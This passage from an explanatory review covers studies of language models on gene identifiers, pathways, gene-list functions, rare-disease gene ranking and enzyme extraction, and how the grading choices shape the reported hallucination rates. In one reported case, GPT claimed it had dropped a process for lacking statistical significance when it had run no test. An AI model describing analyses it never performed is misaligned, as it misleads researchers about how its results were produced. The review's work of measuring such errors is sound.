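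| TSPAN16 (human) | Claude: ENSG00000177697 | The identifier of CD151 | Passes |
| ANKS6 (human) | ChatGPT: ENSG00000108779 | No such identifier | Fails |
| MAP1LC3C (human) | DeepSeek: ENSG00000162339 | No such identifier | Fails |
| Cars2 (mouse) | Claude: ENSMUSG00000025958 | The identifier of Creb1 | Passes |
| Adamts17 (mouse) | DeepSeek: ENSMUSG00000031977 | An identifier that Ensembl has retired | Depends on the release |

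A biologist who wants data on ACAT1 and ANKS6 might paste the two codes into a database search. The code for ANKS6 returns nothing, so the biologist sees that something is wrong. The code for ACAT1 returns a complete, real record, but for a different gene, HNRNPD. An analysis program that reads only the code will attach HNRNPD's measurements to ACAT1 without any error message. Checking that each code exists would therefore catch only the ANKS6 error, and catching the ACAT1 error requires checking that the code matches the gene.

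Existence checks may be even less useful when the answer is a gene symbol, because a wrong answer can be another real gene. For the Affymetrix code 206943_at, DeepSeek gave CXCR4, a real gene, instead of TGFBR1. Gemini and Llama also named real but incorrect genes for two other probes, answering RPL7 instead of MATN4 and ZNF768 instead of TMPRSS6.

Most of the wrong codes did exist, so the chatbots were probably reproducing identifiers from their training text and attaching them to the wrong genes. If a model picked the last six digits at random, there would be a million possible codes but only about 44,400 approved gene symbols, so about one code in 20 would belong to a gene with such a symbol. Even a model that had learned which ranges of numbers are most crowded would probably produce many codes that don't exist. Some of the wrong answers, such as IL13 and CXCR4, are much-studied genes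 whose codes would have appeared often in training text, but Forero selected the examples, so they can't show how common this is.

Llama answered "Not found" for SPNS3, whose identifier is ENSG00000182557. Forero includes this among the published examples of confabulation, although Llama did not invent an identifier. GeneTuring's graders might have counted the answer as an abstention, but a user could take it to mean that the gene has no identifier.

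### Where the chatbots did better

The same chatbots generally did well at finding the mouse orthologues of human genes, meaning the corresponding genes in mice. As with gene symbols, the answer is usually easy to infer, because most pairs differ only in capitalization, such as human ACAT1 and mouse Acat1. The high scores therefore do not show that the models knew anything about the evolution of these genes.

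The models also did well overall at using GO terms to name the biological processes a gene takes part in. Their errors were plausible. For example, Llama gave "transcription regulation" for ZNF804B, a gene with no GO term for a biological process. This is a hallucination under Huang and colleagues' rule, although the answer could still be true.

Results were worse for KEGG, a database that assigns genes to a fixed list of pathways, which are chains of reactions and signals in the cell. For TUBA1A, which encodes a building block of the cell's microtubules, ChatGPT answered "microtubule dynamics", which fairly describes what the protein is involved in but isn't one of the gene's KEGG pathways. Grok assigned MMP12 to "ECM-receptor interaction", which is a real pathway, but KEGG doesn't place MMP12 in any pathway. Checking only that the pathway's name exists would not catch Grok's error.

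Two tasks involved changing short DNA sequences by a rule. One was to simulate bisulfite treatment, a laboratory method after which cytosine (C) reads as thymine (T). Gemini received a sequence with four Cs, TAC GCG ATC GTG GCA ATT. It converted the first correctly, left two unchanged and turned the last into a G. In another sequence, Llama converted only one of five Cs. In real DNA, a chemical tag called a methyl group protects some Cs from the treatment, mostly those followed by a G. Three of the four Cs that Llama left unchanged are followed by a G, so it may have treated them as methylated, but this doesn't explain the fourth.

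In the other task, ChatGPT had to say how a one-letter change in DNA affects the protein. When GTG becomes ATG, the amino acid valine becomes methionine. ChatGPT answered that glutamic acid becomes lysine, which would be right for a change from GAG to AAG. Any biology textbook contains the table needed, so rarity in the training text can't explain the error. Forero used only five sequences for each of these two tasks, enough to show that such mistakes happen but too few to estimate their rate reliably.

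Forero also asked the chatbots to read a volcano plot, a chart that shows which genes have become more or less active. The plot used invented data so that no chatbot could have seen it before, and it marked seven genes as more active and three as less active. Several chatbots misread it. Gemini listed TRIM15 and RETSAT as more active when they were less active. Claude named STX2B and TRIM37, and DeepSeek named TBM18 and STIC10, none of which were in the plot. These errors are closer to those of literature-mining tools than to failures of memory, because the right answer was in the image. The only task on which all six chatbots succeeded was writing code to draw such a plot.

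### Valid terms with invalid numbers

In *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT generate pairs of terms instead of asking it about particular genes. Each pair matched a disease with a drug, a symptom, or a gene and its GO term. They collected 13,099 records, each of which was supposed to include the official identifiers. They used models from the GPT-4 family, and the prompt printed in the paper ran on GPT-4o.

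They then looked for each term in the relevant ontology, a standard vocabulary that also lists synonyms. Between 88% and 97% of the disease names matched an official name, depending on the type of pair. With synonyms included, 91% of the drug names matched. The paper's summary reports 88% to 98% for genetic information, but its table shows 80% for gene names and 96% for the GO processes. Symptoms matched least often, at 49% by official name and 61% with synonyms. Many of the unmatched symptoms were ordinary phrases, such as "sad mood" where the ontology has "depression", so the symptom figures understate how many were sensible.

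The identifiers, however, were often invalid or redundant, according to Hamed and colleagues, who give no rate. In one of their sample records, as printed, hypertension has the number DOID:9351, while the Human Disease Ontology entry elsewhere in the same paper gives DOID:10763. In another sample, three symptoms have the numbers 1001, 1002 and 1003 in order of appearance, so ChatGPT seems to have generated consecutive numbers rather than reproduced existing identifiers.

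*How well does ChatGPT diagnose your medical symptoms?*, Binghamton University's account of the same research, adds that ChatGPT made up accession numbers for GenBank, the US archive of DNA sequences, but it too gives no count. The study therefore confirms the contrast between valid names and unreliable numbers that Pericharla and colleagues measured, but adds little about its size.

Matching the terms checks only whether the names exist. It shows that ChatGPT can name real diseases and drugs, which is fairly easy when the model can choose which ones to mention. It does not test whether the disease and drug in each pair are related. The sample records pair breast cancer with carbamazepine (an epilepsy drug), asthma with zidovudine (an HIV drug), and high cholesterol with fluoxetine (an antidepressant). All six names are valid, but none of the three drugs is a standard treatment for the disease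 it is paired with.

### Why appearing in the same abstract proves little

To check the pairs themselves, Hamed and colleagues searched abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They counted a pair as verified if both terms appeared together in at least one abstract. For 2020 to 2024, they verified 90% of the disease–drug pairs, 89% of the disease–gene pairs and 62% of the disease–symptom pairs.

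This test is very easy to pass because the search counts any abstract that mentions both the drug and the disease. The drug may treat the disease, cause it or have failed in a trial, or some patients may simply have had two conditions. Hamed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the abstracts' claims about the pairs.

Chance alone can also produce many matches. Suppose a collection has 500,000 abstracts, of which 5,000 mention a certain disease and 500 mention a certain drug. If the two have nothing to do with each other, the expected number of abstracts that mention both is

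5,000 × 500 / 500,000 = 5,

and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−5), or more than 99%. The collections in this study had between 250,000 and 650,000 abstracts, so unrelated pairs of common terms would often pass.

Hamed and colleagues report no control to show how much of the 90% was due to chance. They could have shuffled the list, so that each disease had a random drug from another pair, and run the same search. If 80% of the shuffled pairs had also passed, the result for ChatGPT's own pairs would mean little.

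The test can also miss true pairs, because they may be absent from the abstracts or appear under other names. Losartan, a drug for high blood pressure, rarely appeared with hypertensive heart disease, although Hamed and colleagues cite evidence that it helps treat such conditions. They therefore call missing pairs unverified rather than false.

Hamed and colleagues also had four GPT-4 models write roughly 5,000 abstracts each and searched them for the original pairs. GPT-4o's abstracts contained 29% of the disease–symptom pairs, 14% of the disease–drug pairs and 1.5% of the disease–gene pairs, and the other models' abstracts mostly contained fewer. They take the overlap as a sign that the pairs were not random. It is weak evidence that the pairs were correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

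### No tests of 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a closed-book run of GeneTuring on a model released in 2026, or a repeat of the tests by Forero or Hamed and colleagues. The most recent run of all 1,600 GeneTuring questions is in *GeneGenie*, published in August 2026. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Without tools, that model answered 253 questions correctly (15.8%), the most of the six models tested. The others were Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

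That figure is probably too low. GeneGenie's developers required an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer could be marked wrong because it was inside a longer sentence or used "Homo sapiens" instead of "human". Five of the 16 modules also require a genome sequence or running a program, so a closed-book model can answer few of their questions. But even if all 253 correct answers came from the other 11 modules, the score on those modules would be only 23%. The exact-match count does not separate wrong answers from abstentions, so the remaining answers cannot all be counted as hallucinations.

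Other recent work on GeneTuring is mostly about tools. For instance, *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Abedini, Shami and Silvello, 2026) used the older 12-module version to compare systems that query databases. Huang and colleagues asked 27 models about gene synonyms and chromosome locations, but their paper dates from January 2026.

*Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (July 2026) tested GPT-4o on a related task, reading descriptions of experiments and assigning standard terms. The model was right for 77% of the experiments when choosing among 156 mouse strains, and for 59% when choosing among more than 46,000 cell-line terms. The study concludes that the latest models may bring small improvements at a much higher cost. That conclusion may not apply to closed-book questions, because the task relies more on reading than on recall.

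Recall may improve more. In the tests by Pericharla and colleagues, accuracy on GO numbers rose steeply from the smallest model to GPT-4o, so models from 2026 may recall many more of the common identifiers than the models tested here. Accuracy on HGNC numbers improved much less, and a number that appears in one paper or none will remain hard for a model of any size to learn.

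## Tests on poorly studied genes, gene lists and explanations

GeneTuring counts abstentions, but nearly all of its questions have an answer, so a model that abstains misses a chance to be right. Other researchers have asked questions on which a careful model should abstain. To grade the replies, they need to know that there is nothing to report, which is harder to establish than which chromosome a gene is on.

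### Questions with no recorded answer

The largest test of this kind is SciHorizon-Gene, which Huang and colleagues built from NCBI's gene records, the Gene Ontology and PubMed abstracts. It covers more than 190,000 human genes, over four times as many as have approved symbols, because it includes many predicted genes that researchers have barely studied. Software turned the records into more than 540,000 questions, and each of 27 models answered a sample of 2,710. Models sometimes pick an option because of its position, so Huang and colleagues moved the right option through every position, which raised the number of prompts to 9,010 per model.

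The "no right answer" questions are about genes with no recorded synonym or chromosome location. "No right answer" is the correct choice, and any other counts as a hallucination. Abstaining is easier here than in ordinary use, because the prompt offers it as an option. A model that always abstained would get full marks on these questions, so the result means little without the same model's score on questions that have an answer.

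Within each family of models, the larger and newer ones usually hallucinated less. Most models also did better on synonyms than on chromosome locations. Huang and colleagues chart these results but don't give a percentage for each model. They do give every model's score on each type of question, but those scores combine the "no right answer" items with the rest. This table gives a selection of those scores, in percent. It includes four of the eight question types averaged in the overall score.

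| Model | Synonyms | Chromosome location | Gene type | Gene Ontology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | 53.5 | 73.9 | 43.2 | 61.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9 | 47.9 | 74.2 | 34.6 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.5 | 44.9 | 64.8 | 35.5 | 58.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0 | 38.1 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.6 | 39.6 | 67.9 | 28.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 56.2 | 69.7 | 17.6 | 56.1 |
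| Llama 3.1 405B | 82.5 | 36.3 | 60.3 | 23.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6 | 14.0 | 63.3 | 25.4 | 45.8 |
| BioMistral 7B | 48.8 | 15.8 | 29.6 | 9.8 | 33.6 |

The newest models in the test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. GPT-5 had the best overall score, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both synonyms and locations. GPT-4o resisted hallucination best among the eight leading models, although it did poorly on Gene Ontology terms. A model's ability to decline questions seems largely separate from its knowledge of genes.

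Extra training on biomedical text did not help much. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its Gemma 3 model, averaged about 45% on the seven question types that both models completed, against 48% for the ordinary version. Huang and colleagues suggest that papers and clinical notes contain few of the detailed gene attributes that the test covers.

When a question had several right answers, such as the proteins related to a gene, precision was almost always higher than recall, meaning the models left out correct items more often than they chose wrong ones. But they mostly picked from a printed list, so they had little chance to invent anything.

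### Genes without a proper name

NCBI gives a predicted gene a provisional name starting with "LOC" until the gene receives a standard symbol. The digits that follow are a database number, so the name doesn't indicate the gene's function. Few papers discuss these genes. Huang and colleagues tested models on LOC genes and genes with standard symbols in three multiple-choice tasks, and the models were much more accurate on the genes with standard symbols.

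The theory of rare facts predicts this gap, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that either the rarity of LOC genes in text or their uninformative names could explain it. Comparing LOC genes with named genes that have equally few papers would help separate the two explanations.

### Does an empty field prove a statement false?

An empty database field is stronger evidence of hallucination for gene synonyms than for chromosome locations. A synonym exists only if somebody has used it, so if a thorough search of papers and databases finds no other name for a gene, a model that supplies one has almost certainly made it up. But a gene in the cell nucleus sits on some chromosome whether or not anyone has recorded which. A model that names a chromosome at random will sometimes be right, and the marker cannot tell when.

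The questions about location therefore test whether a model recognises a lack of evidence. This matters because a biologist should not rely on a lucky guess, but a wrong choice on such a question does not show that the model stated something false. For a better check, researchers could take database fields that were empty in an older release and filled in a newer one, then count how many of a model's supposed hallucinations turned out to be true. The model would have to be trained before the newer release came out.

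Another solution is to ask about things that do not exist. Münch, Safaei and colleagues do this in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a test from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany. They generated 200 false names for microbes and checked that no recognised database contained them. The names come in four groups of 50:

| How the name was made | Example |
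|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
| Two Latin words | Corpus magnum |
| A real genus with an invented species | Escherichia phantasmus |
| An invented genus with a real species name | Pseudobacterium coli |

They asked 57 models how much they knew about each microbe. All three versions of the question allowed the answers "limited", "intermediate" and "extensive", and two also allowed "NA", meaning that the model had no information. The best models chose "intermediate" or "extensive" for at most 0.5% of the prompts, and the worst did so for about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a hallucination, the range becomes 0.5% to 92%.

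To rank the models, Münch and colleagues give 3 points for "NA" or a refusal, 2 for "limited", 1 for "intermediate" and 0 for "extensive", and then take the average. A model that chose "NA" for 40% of the prompts, "limited" for another 40%, "intermediate" for 15% and "extensive" for 5% would score

0.40 × 3 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.15.

The scale slightly penalises models that follow instructions. On the version without "NA", a model that knows nothing and follows the instructions can only choose "limited", which scores 2 points. Its average over the three versions therefore can't exceed 2.67, while a model that refuses against the instructions can reach 3. "Limited" is also a defensible answer for *Escherichia phantasmus*, because the model does know something about *Escherichia*.

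The more serious limitation is that the models only rated their own knowledge. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, which also tested up to 57 models, calls this self-assessment. A model that answers "NA" might still write a fluent description of *Pseudobacterium coli* if asked. Münch and colleagues also ask about thousands of real bacteria, to catch models that report no knowledge of any species, and check whether the knowledge a model reports rises with the number of Google results for the species.

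### Lists of genes with nothing in common

Many experiments produce a list of genes, such as those that became more active after a drug treatment, and biologists want to know what the genes have in common. The usual method, enrichment analysis, compares the list with the genes that a database assigns to each function and tests whether the overlap is larger than expected by chance. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2023 on this task and included lists whose genes should have had nothing in common.

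Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) started with the genes filed under 100 GO terms. For each term, they also made one gene list that was half random and another that was entirely random. The models had to name the main process that the genes perform and rate their confidence from 0 to 1. In the prompt, which is printed in full in the preprint, they told the model to answer "System of unrelated proteins", with a confidence of zero, if it could find no prominent process.

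GPT-4 gave that answer for 87% of the random lists, and it rated 96% of the real ones with medium or high confidence. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2 70B received the same instruction but often gave confident answers for random lists. In one example, Llama 2 gave a confidence of 0.87 to each of the real, half-random and random lists. Enrichment analysis also made mistakes, finding a significant term for 27% of the random lists, about twice as many as GPT-4 named.

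The half-random lists are harder to score, because half of the genes in each list share a function and naming it is not a mistake. Enrichment analysis nearly always returned a term for these lists, whereas GPT-4 lowered its confidence. Still, Hu and colleagues treat GPT-4's response as the better one.

GPT-4's confidence is a better guide to whether the genes belong together than to whether the name is right. In a larger sample of 1,000 real GO lists, 60% of its names were close to the official term and another 13% matched a broader one. The remaining 27% matched neither, although GPT-4 had rated only 4% of the real lists in the smaller sample with low or no confidence. Some of the unmatched names may still be valid. For three genes filed under "dendritic cell dendrite assembly", GPT-4 proposed a name about lymphocyte homing, for which the same genes are also essential.

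Nobody knows in advance whether the genes in a list from a real experiment have anything in common. GPT-4 named 135 of 300 such lists, and enrichment analysis named 229. Hu and colleagues then kept only names that were reasonably specific to the list, requiring an overlap of at least 20% between the genes in the list and all human genes associated with the name. That left 21 names from GPT-4 and 4 from enrichment analysis. GPT-4 may have been right not to name the other 165 lists, or it may have missed a function that a specialist would have seen.

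### A preference for famous genes

A model that does not abstain often names a well-known gene. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*. They gave two GPT models and three Llama 2 models descriptions of the symptoms of patients with known genetic diagnoses, and asked for 10 or 50 genes to test. They ran most of the experiments in 2023.

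With the most detailed prompt, lengthening GPT-4's lists from 10 genes to 50 raised the share that included the right gene from 13.9% to only 17.0%. GPT-4 never listed 88 of the 165 genes that were the correct diagnosis for at least one patient, and the smallest Llama 2 model never listed 151. Yet GPT-4 listed FOXG1, which was not the diagnosis for any patient in the original collection, in 22% of the experiments with 10-gene lists and 29% of those with 50-gene lists.

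Kim and colleagues found that the models were more likely to name genes with more results on Google Scholar. BRCA1, TP53 and PTEN, which are well known from cancer research, had more than 400,000 results each. TAF1 had 9,950, and the GPT models never named it, even for 14 patients whose disease it had caused. Older programs that search a database of symptoms and genes were almost perfect on those patients.

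A gene's fame does not fully explain how accurately the models named it. CDKL5 had only 8,350 results, fewer than TAF1, but some of the models named it accurately. FOXG1 is also a reasonable guess for a child with seizures and delayed development.

The prompts may also have contributed. Kim and colleagues showed the format they wanted with the example "ABC1, BRAC2, BRAC1", in which the last two names look like misspellings of BRCA2 and BRCA1. Some additional experiments used longer examples that contained PTEN, BRCA1, TP53 and FOXG1. Models can copy from such examples. A version of Llama 2 that was not trained for conversation always began its answer with a gene from the prompt. Copying could have inflated the count for BRCA1, but it would not explain why so many little-studied genes never appeared.

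Asking for a fixed number of genes also encourages invention. All five models made up gene symbols, particularly when asked for 50. GPT-3.5 once started from OPA1, a real gene, and continued in sequence to OPA50. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could do this because it splits symbols into fragments and can recombine them. Checking that each symbol exists would catch OPA50 but not a real gene, such as FOXG1, listed for a patient who has a different disease.

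### Experts read the answers

Written explanations are harder to mark than multiple-choice answers or lists of gene symbols. One explanation may mix true claims, false claims and claims too vague to check, so researchers have to read it. In a study by Hu and colleagues, four scientists checked 403 sentences from essays that GPT-4 wrote about 20 gene lists from experiments. They counted a sentence as verified only if they found published evidence for every fact in it. According to the preprint, they stopped looking after about ten minutes.

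They verified 354 sentences, or 88%. In 15 of the others, GPT-4 had put a gene in the wrong category. For example, it linked WDTC1 to cell division and cell death, but the gene's protein helps mark other proteins for destruction and has a role in obesity. The remaining 34 sentences were speculation, such as the suggestion that REN "may be affected by vesicular trafficking processes".

The same text therefore has a hallucination rate of 4% if only wrong categories count, or 12% if every unverified sentence does. The stricter rule treats a guess that GPT-4 worded as a guess the same as a flat error, and it depends on the ten-minute limit. But even a 12% rate can affect most readers, because the 20 essays contained 49 unverified sentences, an average of between two and three per essay.

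Hu and colleagues also built a program that searched PubMed for papers to support the essays. The papers all existed because they came from a search, but the titles and abstracts of 106 out of 489 citations (22%) did not clearly support the sentence they were attached to. Some of those papers may have contained the evidence in the main text, which the reviewers did not systematically read.

Joachimiak and colleagues found no hallucinations among GPT-3.5's terms, using a more lenient rule under which a term passed if it described any gene in the list. They tested 70 lists of 3 to 200 human genes and a slightly altered copy of each. The terms that the Gene Ontology did not support included outdated terms and near misses, such as "regulation of collagen metabolism" where the database has "collagen metabolism". In one case, GPT-3.5 gave "glucose transmembrane transporter activity" for a list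 in which one gene transports glucose-6-phosphate, a closely related compound.

Describing at least one gene becomes easier as the list grows. Suppose a term applies to 1% of all human genes. A random list of 15 genes will contain at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99^15 = 14%,

and for a list of 200 the probability is 87%. A broad term that applies to 10% of genes would fit at least one gene in 79% of random lists of 15. A model could therefore write down familiar functions without looking at a long list and rarely be caught. Joachimiak and colleagues themselves advise against replacing enrichment analysis with a language model.

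In some runs, the prompt included a description of each gene, so the task was closer to summarising a text than to recalling facts. In one test, Joachimiak and colleagues paired the symbols of genes that break down sugar with descriptions of unrelated genes. The model's summary reflected the descriptions, not the symbols. A model that relies this heavily on the supplied text is less likely to invent a function, but it will repeat any errors in the text.

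Joachimiak and colleagues checked only the lists of terms, not the accompanying prose. In one reply, GPT said that it had left out a process because the process was not statistically significant, but it had run no statistical test. The process was indeed not significant, which makes the note more misleading, because a reader who checked it would conclude that GPT had done the calculation. GeneAgent, which NIH researchers developed later, checks a model's claims about a gene list against curated databases.

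### Missing genes and convincing explanations

In *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025) also studied rare diseases, but they gave the models the candidate genes. Each prompt contained a patient's symptoms and 5 to 100 genes for the model to rank, one of which caused the disease. They tested November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as well as Falcon 180B, an open model. In one prompt they only asked for a ranking, and in the other they also gave an example, described how to reason and told the model to include only genes from the list.

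They counted a ranking as a hallucination if it left out a gene or contained a new one. This table gives the results for patients from the GPCards database, whose symptoms were described in ordinary words.

| Model | Prompt | Rankings with a missing gene | Rankings with an added gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Simple | 42.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | With example | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Simple | 56.8% | 0.8% |
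| GPT-3.5 | With example | 46.4% | 30.4% |
| Falcon 180B | Simple | 44.0% | 6.8% |
| Falcon 180B | With example | 12.0% | 30.8% |

The models usually omitted genes more often than they added them, but Falcon did the reverse with the longer prompt. That prompt explicitly forbade adding genes, yet GPT-3.5 and Falcon added them much more often with it, perhaps because they copied gene names from the example.

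The percentages are shares of rankings, and a ranking of 100 genes fails if a single one is missing. If a model dropped 1% of genes at random, about 5% of the rankings of 5 genes and 63% of the rankings of 100 would be incomplete. Averaged over the five list sizes in the study, 37% of rankings would be incomplete, close to GPT-4's 42%. A low rate of omission could therefore produce these high percentages, but an omission still matters if the missing gene is the one that caused the disease, as it sometimes was.

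Kafkas and colleagues conclude that standard terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology led to fewer of these errors than ordinary words. This holds for GPT-4 with the simple prompt, where the share of rankings with a missing gene was 42% with ordinary words and about 15% in the two datasets that used standard terms. With the longer prompt, the share was higher with standard terms, at about 25% compared with 15%. The datasets also contained different patients, so the wording of the symptoms may not explain either difference.

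GPT-4 was then tested on 32 families with undiagnosed diseases, whose data had never been public, and experts scored its explanations for the top five genes. Out of a maximum of 5, the explanations averaged 3.8 for truth, 2.2 for informativeness, 2.1 for relevance and 1.8 for completeness. Most were true but of little use. For example, a statement that a gene belongs to a certain gene family may be accurate without explaining a child's symptoms.

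The false statements were hard to spot. In two cases, a related fact made them more believable. GPT-4 described GPR107 as a receptor for glucose. The gene does encode a receptor and may affect glucose metabolism indirectly, but Kafkas and colleagues found no evidence that the receptor binds glucose. For a patient with Legg–Perthes disease, a hip disorder, GPT-4 linked SMPD3 to the disease. The researchers found no such link, but mice without a working copy of the gene are unusually small, and the patient was short.

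GPT-4 also invented a "TOR3A syndrome" with some of the patient's symptoms. No such syndrome appears in the literature, but the related gene TOR1A causes a movement disorder. GPT-4 also linked MYH4 to deafness, a condition associated with MYH14 instead. Kafkas and colleagues saw several mix-ups of this kind. They resemble the errors that Hu, Tong and colleagues found when models confused two similar scientists. In both cases, an association with one name replaced the facts about another.

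GPT-4 sometimes chose plausible genes even when it explained them poorly. Experts considered at least one of its top five genes plausible in 16 of the 32 families, compared with 11 for Exomiser, a program designed for the task. In five families whose cause was known, GPT-4 placed the right gene in its top five every time and Exomiser did so twice. Five families are too few to rank the two methods, but a clinician could reasonably use GPT-4's list to decide which genes to investigate while ignoring its explanations.

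### Task, model and marking rule

The choice of model has a large effect when everything else stays the same. In the microbe test, identical questions produced claims of substantial knowledge in less than 1% of cases for some models and about 65% for others. GPT-4 also abstained far more often on random gene lists than the other four models given the same instructions. But differences between models cannot explain why GPT-3.5's results varied so much between studies. Joachimiak and colleagues found no hallucinated terms in its answers, and Groza and colleagues found that at most 1% of the distinct HPO numbers it gave did not exist. But Kafkas and colleagues found that more than half of its rankings with the simple prompt were missing a gene.

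Part of that difference comes from the task. When Kafkas and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 candidate genes, it ranked the right one first in 56% to 70% of cases. When Kim and colleagues gave it no candidates, its ten suggestions included the right gene only 14% of the time. The studies used different patients and versions of GPT-4, but choosing from a list is easier than naming one gene out of some 20,000. The other candidates in the Kafkas study were also random, so few of them would have fitted the symptoms.

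The marking rule matters at least as much. If a model were given 15 random genes, one of them involved in processing fats, and answered "lipid metabolism", Hu and colleagues would count this as false confidence because the genes have no common function. Joachimiak and colleagues would accept the term because it describes one of the genes. The absence of hallucinations in one study therefore does not contradict the false confidence in the other.

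Automatic marking can penalise true statements. Huang and colleagues asked language models to summarise the gene SHOC2 and measured how closely each answer matched NCBI's description. When they added abstracts about the gene to the prompt, the score for shared wording fell from 0.37 to 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.23 to 0.19 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's longer answer included the enzyme SHOC2 works with and its relevance to cancer treatment, both taken from the abstracts. NCBI's shorter description mentions neither, so the additional facts lowered the score.

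## Enzyme facts extracted by models, compared with human curation

Most of the tests described so far relied on what a model had learned in training. When curators have a model extract facts from a published paper, they can check its answers against the text. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for a model to invent facts in this situation, and studies of extraction from enzyme papers found fairly little invention. They did find many omitted molecules, misread units and real substrates matched to the wrong enzyme.

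### FuncFetch step by step

Smith and colleagues designed FuncFetch to collect the known reactions of plant enzymes, one enzyme family at a time. The workflow has six steps:

1. A program searches PubMed for the name of the family, and keeps only papers that come from 199 chosen journals and match a list of 156 biochemical keywords. Before Smith and colleagues added these restrictions, a search for BAHD acyltransferases also returned papers on bone-anchored hearing devices.
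2. GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) reads each title and abstract and judges whether the paper probably describes an experiment on an enzyme of that family. The settings allow only two answers, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. Zotero, a program for managing references, downloads the selected papers. People fetch the ones it can't get, which was about a quarter of the BAHD papers.
4. GPT-4 extracts the enzymes and their details from each paper twice, once from the PDF and once from plain text. A third request merges the two lists.
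5. Scripts look up every species in NCBI's taxonomy and add its family and kingdom. Curators use this to remove enzymes that do not come from plants. They also remove enzymes of the wrong family and match the rest to UniProt records.
6. A person reads the paper and checks every entry against it.

Smith and colleagues applied the first five steps to nine plant enzyme families, but the sixth only to the BAHD family. GPT-4 screened 26,543 papers and selected 5,459, which yielded 32,605 entries. Screening cost about $65 and extraction about $1,400.

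GPT-4's filtering of abstracts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On a test set of 347 abstracts, about half of them relevant, the first prompt had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.88. Later changes, such as asking whether a paper "describes" an enzyme's activity instead of whether it "directly tests" it, raised the number of accepted papers from 154 to 190. Smith and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest recall, 0.94. This makes sense for a first filter, because later steps can remove irrelevant papers but can't recover relevant ones that were rejected.

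### Precision and recall on the BAHD family

Smith and colleagues tested the extraction against their own hand-made collection of 1,114 reactions by 209 BAHD enzymes, taken from 129 papers. They had reviewed every entry at least twice. The figures in this table come from the paper's results section, but the abstract gives 0.86 and 0.64 for substrates.

| What they compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
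| Substrates | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Whole reactions | 0.81 | 0.49 |

GPT-4 was better at identifying individual compounds than at combining them into reactions. It found about two thirds of the substrates but fewer than half of the reactions, even under a lenient rule that counted a reaction as correct if two of its three compounds were right.

These recall figures cover only the 76 papers that reached the extraction step. The basic PubMed search had found 78 of the 129 papers, and the abstract filter passed 76 of those. If the lost papers contained as many substrates as the others, the recall of the whole workflow was about

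76/129 × 0.65 = 0.38.

A broader search, which also followed NCBI's links between records, found 113 of the papers, and the filter kept 101. If the quality of extraction stayed the same, overall recall would rise to about 0.51. FuncFetch also found 70 relevant papers that the human search had missed, which described 137 more BAHD enzymes.

### The 65 false entries

GPT-4 produced 795 entries from the test papers. Smith and colleagues marked 65 of them as false and 191 as incomplete.

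Forty-five of the false entries were for enzymes from other families, such as decarboxylases and methyltransferases. They came mainly from papers that describe a chain of reactions, each catalyzed by a different enzyme. Such an entry may describe its enzyme correctly and count as false only because the request was for BAHDs, so it could still be useful in a database of all plant enzymes.

The other 20 incorrect entries, 2.5% of all entries, named BAHD enzymes but gave them activities that the text did not support. These errors are more serious because the enzyme belongs in the collection and nothing about the entry looks out of place.

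Omissions were much more common. A BAHD enzyme needs both a donor and an acceptor as substrates. Of 96 entries that listed only one, 74 lacked the donor and 22 lacked the acceptor. Smith and colleagues think GPT-4 may extract acceptors more readily because their names resemble those of the products, while papers tend to discuss the donors elsewhere.

GPT-4's output also changed when it was sent exactly the same request again. Most of the changes were new combinations of the same substrates, products and enzymes. GPT-4 seems to have been fairly consistent about which molecules a paper mentions, but much less consistent about which ones belong to the same reaction.

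### Human enzymes in plant papers

When Smith and colleagues checked the BAHD entries in full, they found no substrates or products that GPT-4 had made up. In other families, they found hallucinations in which GPT-4 listed human, mouse and rat enzymes for papers about plants. The hallucination rate was 0% to 1% in families found mostly in plants, and 3% to 7% among peroxidases, cytochrome P450s and dioxygenases, which occur in all kinds of organisms.

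Smith and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that these entries came from GPT-4's training data. The pattern fits that explanation. The human versions of these widespread enzymes are important in medicine, so the training text probably covers them extensively, whereas BAHD enzymes have no famous human counterpart. The false entries were also repetitive and nearly identical, as one would expect if the model were reproducing familiar text. An unreadable PDF could have a similar effect, because the model would then have little more than the name of the enzyme family to work from.

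The species filter catches entries for non-plant enzymes. If a paper on tomato peroxidases yields an entry for a human enzyme, the script labels it "animal" and a curator deletes it. The filter misses the error when GPT-4 swaps the substrates of two tomato enzymes, because both entries are still labeled "plant".

Deleting every entry that isn't labelled as a plant would also remove some genuine plant enzymes. Biochemists often put a plant gene into bacteria or yeast to produce enough of the enzyme for an experiment, and GPT-4 sometimes listed the host, such as *E. coli*, as the species.

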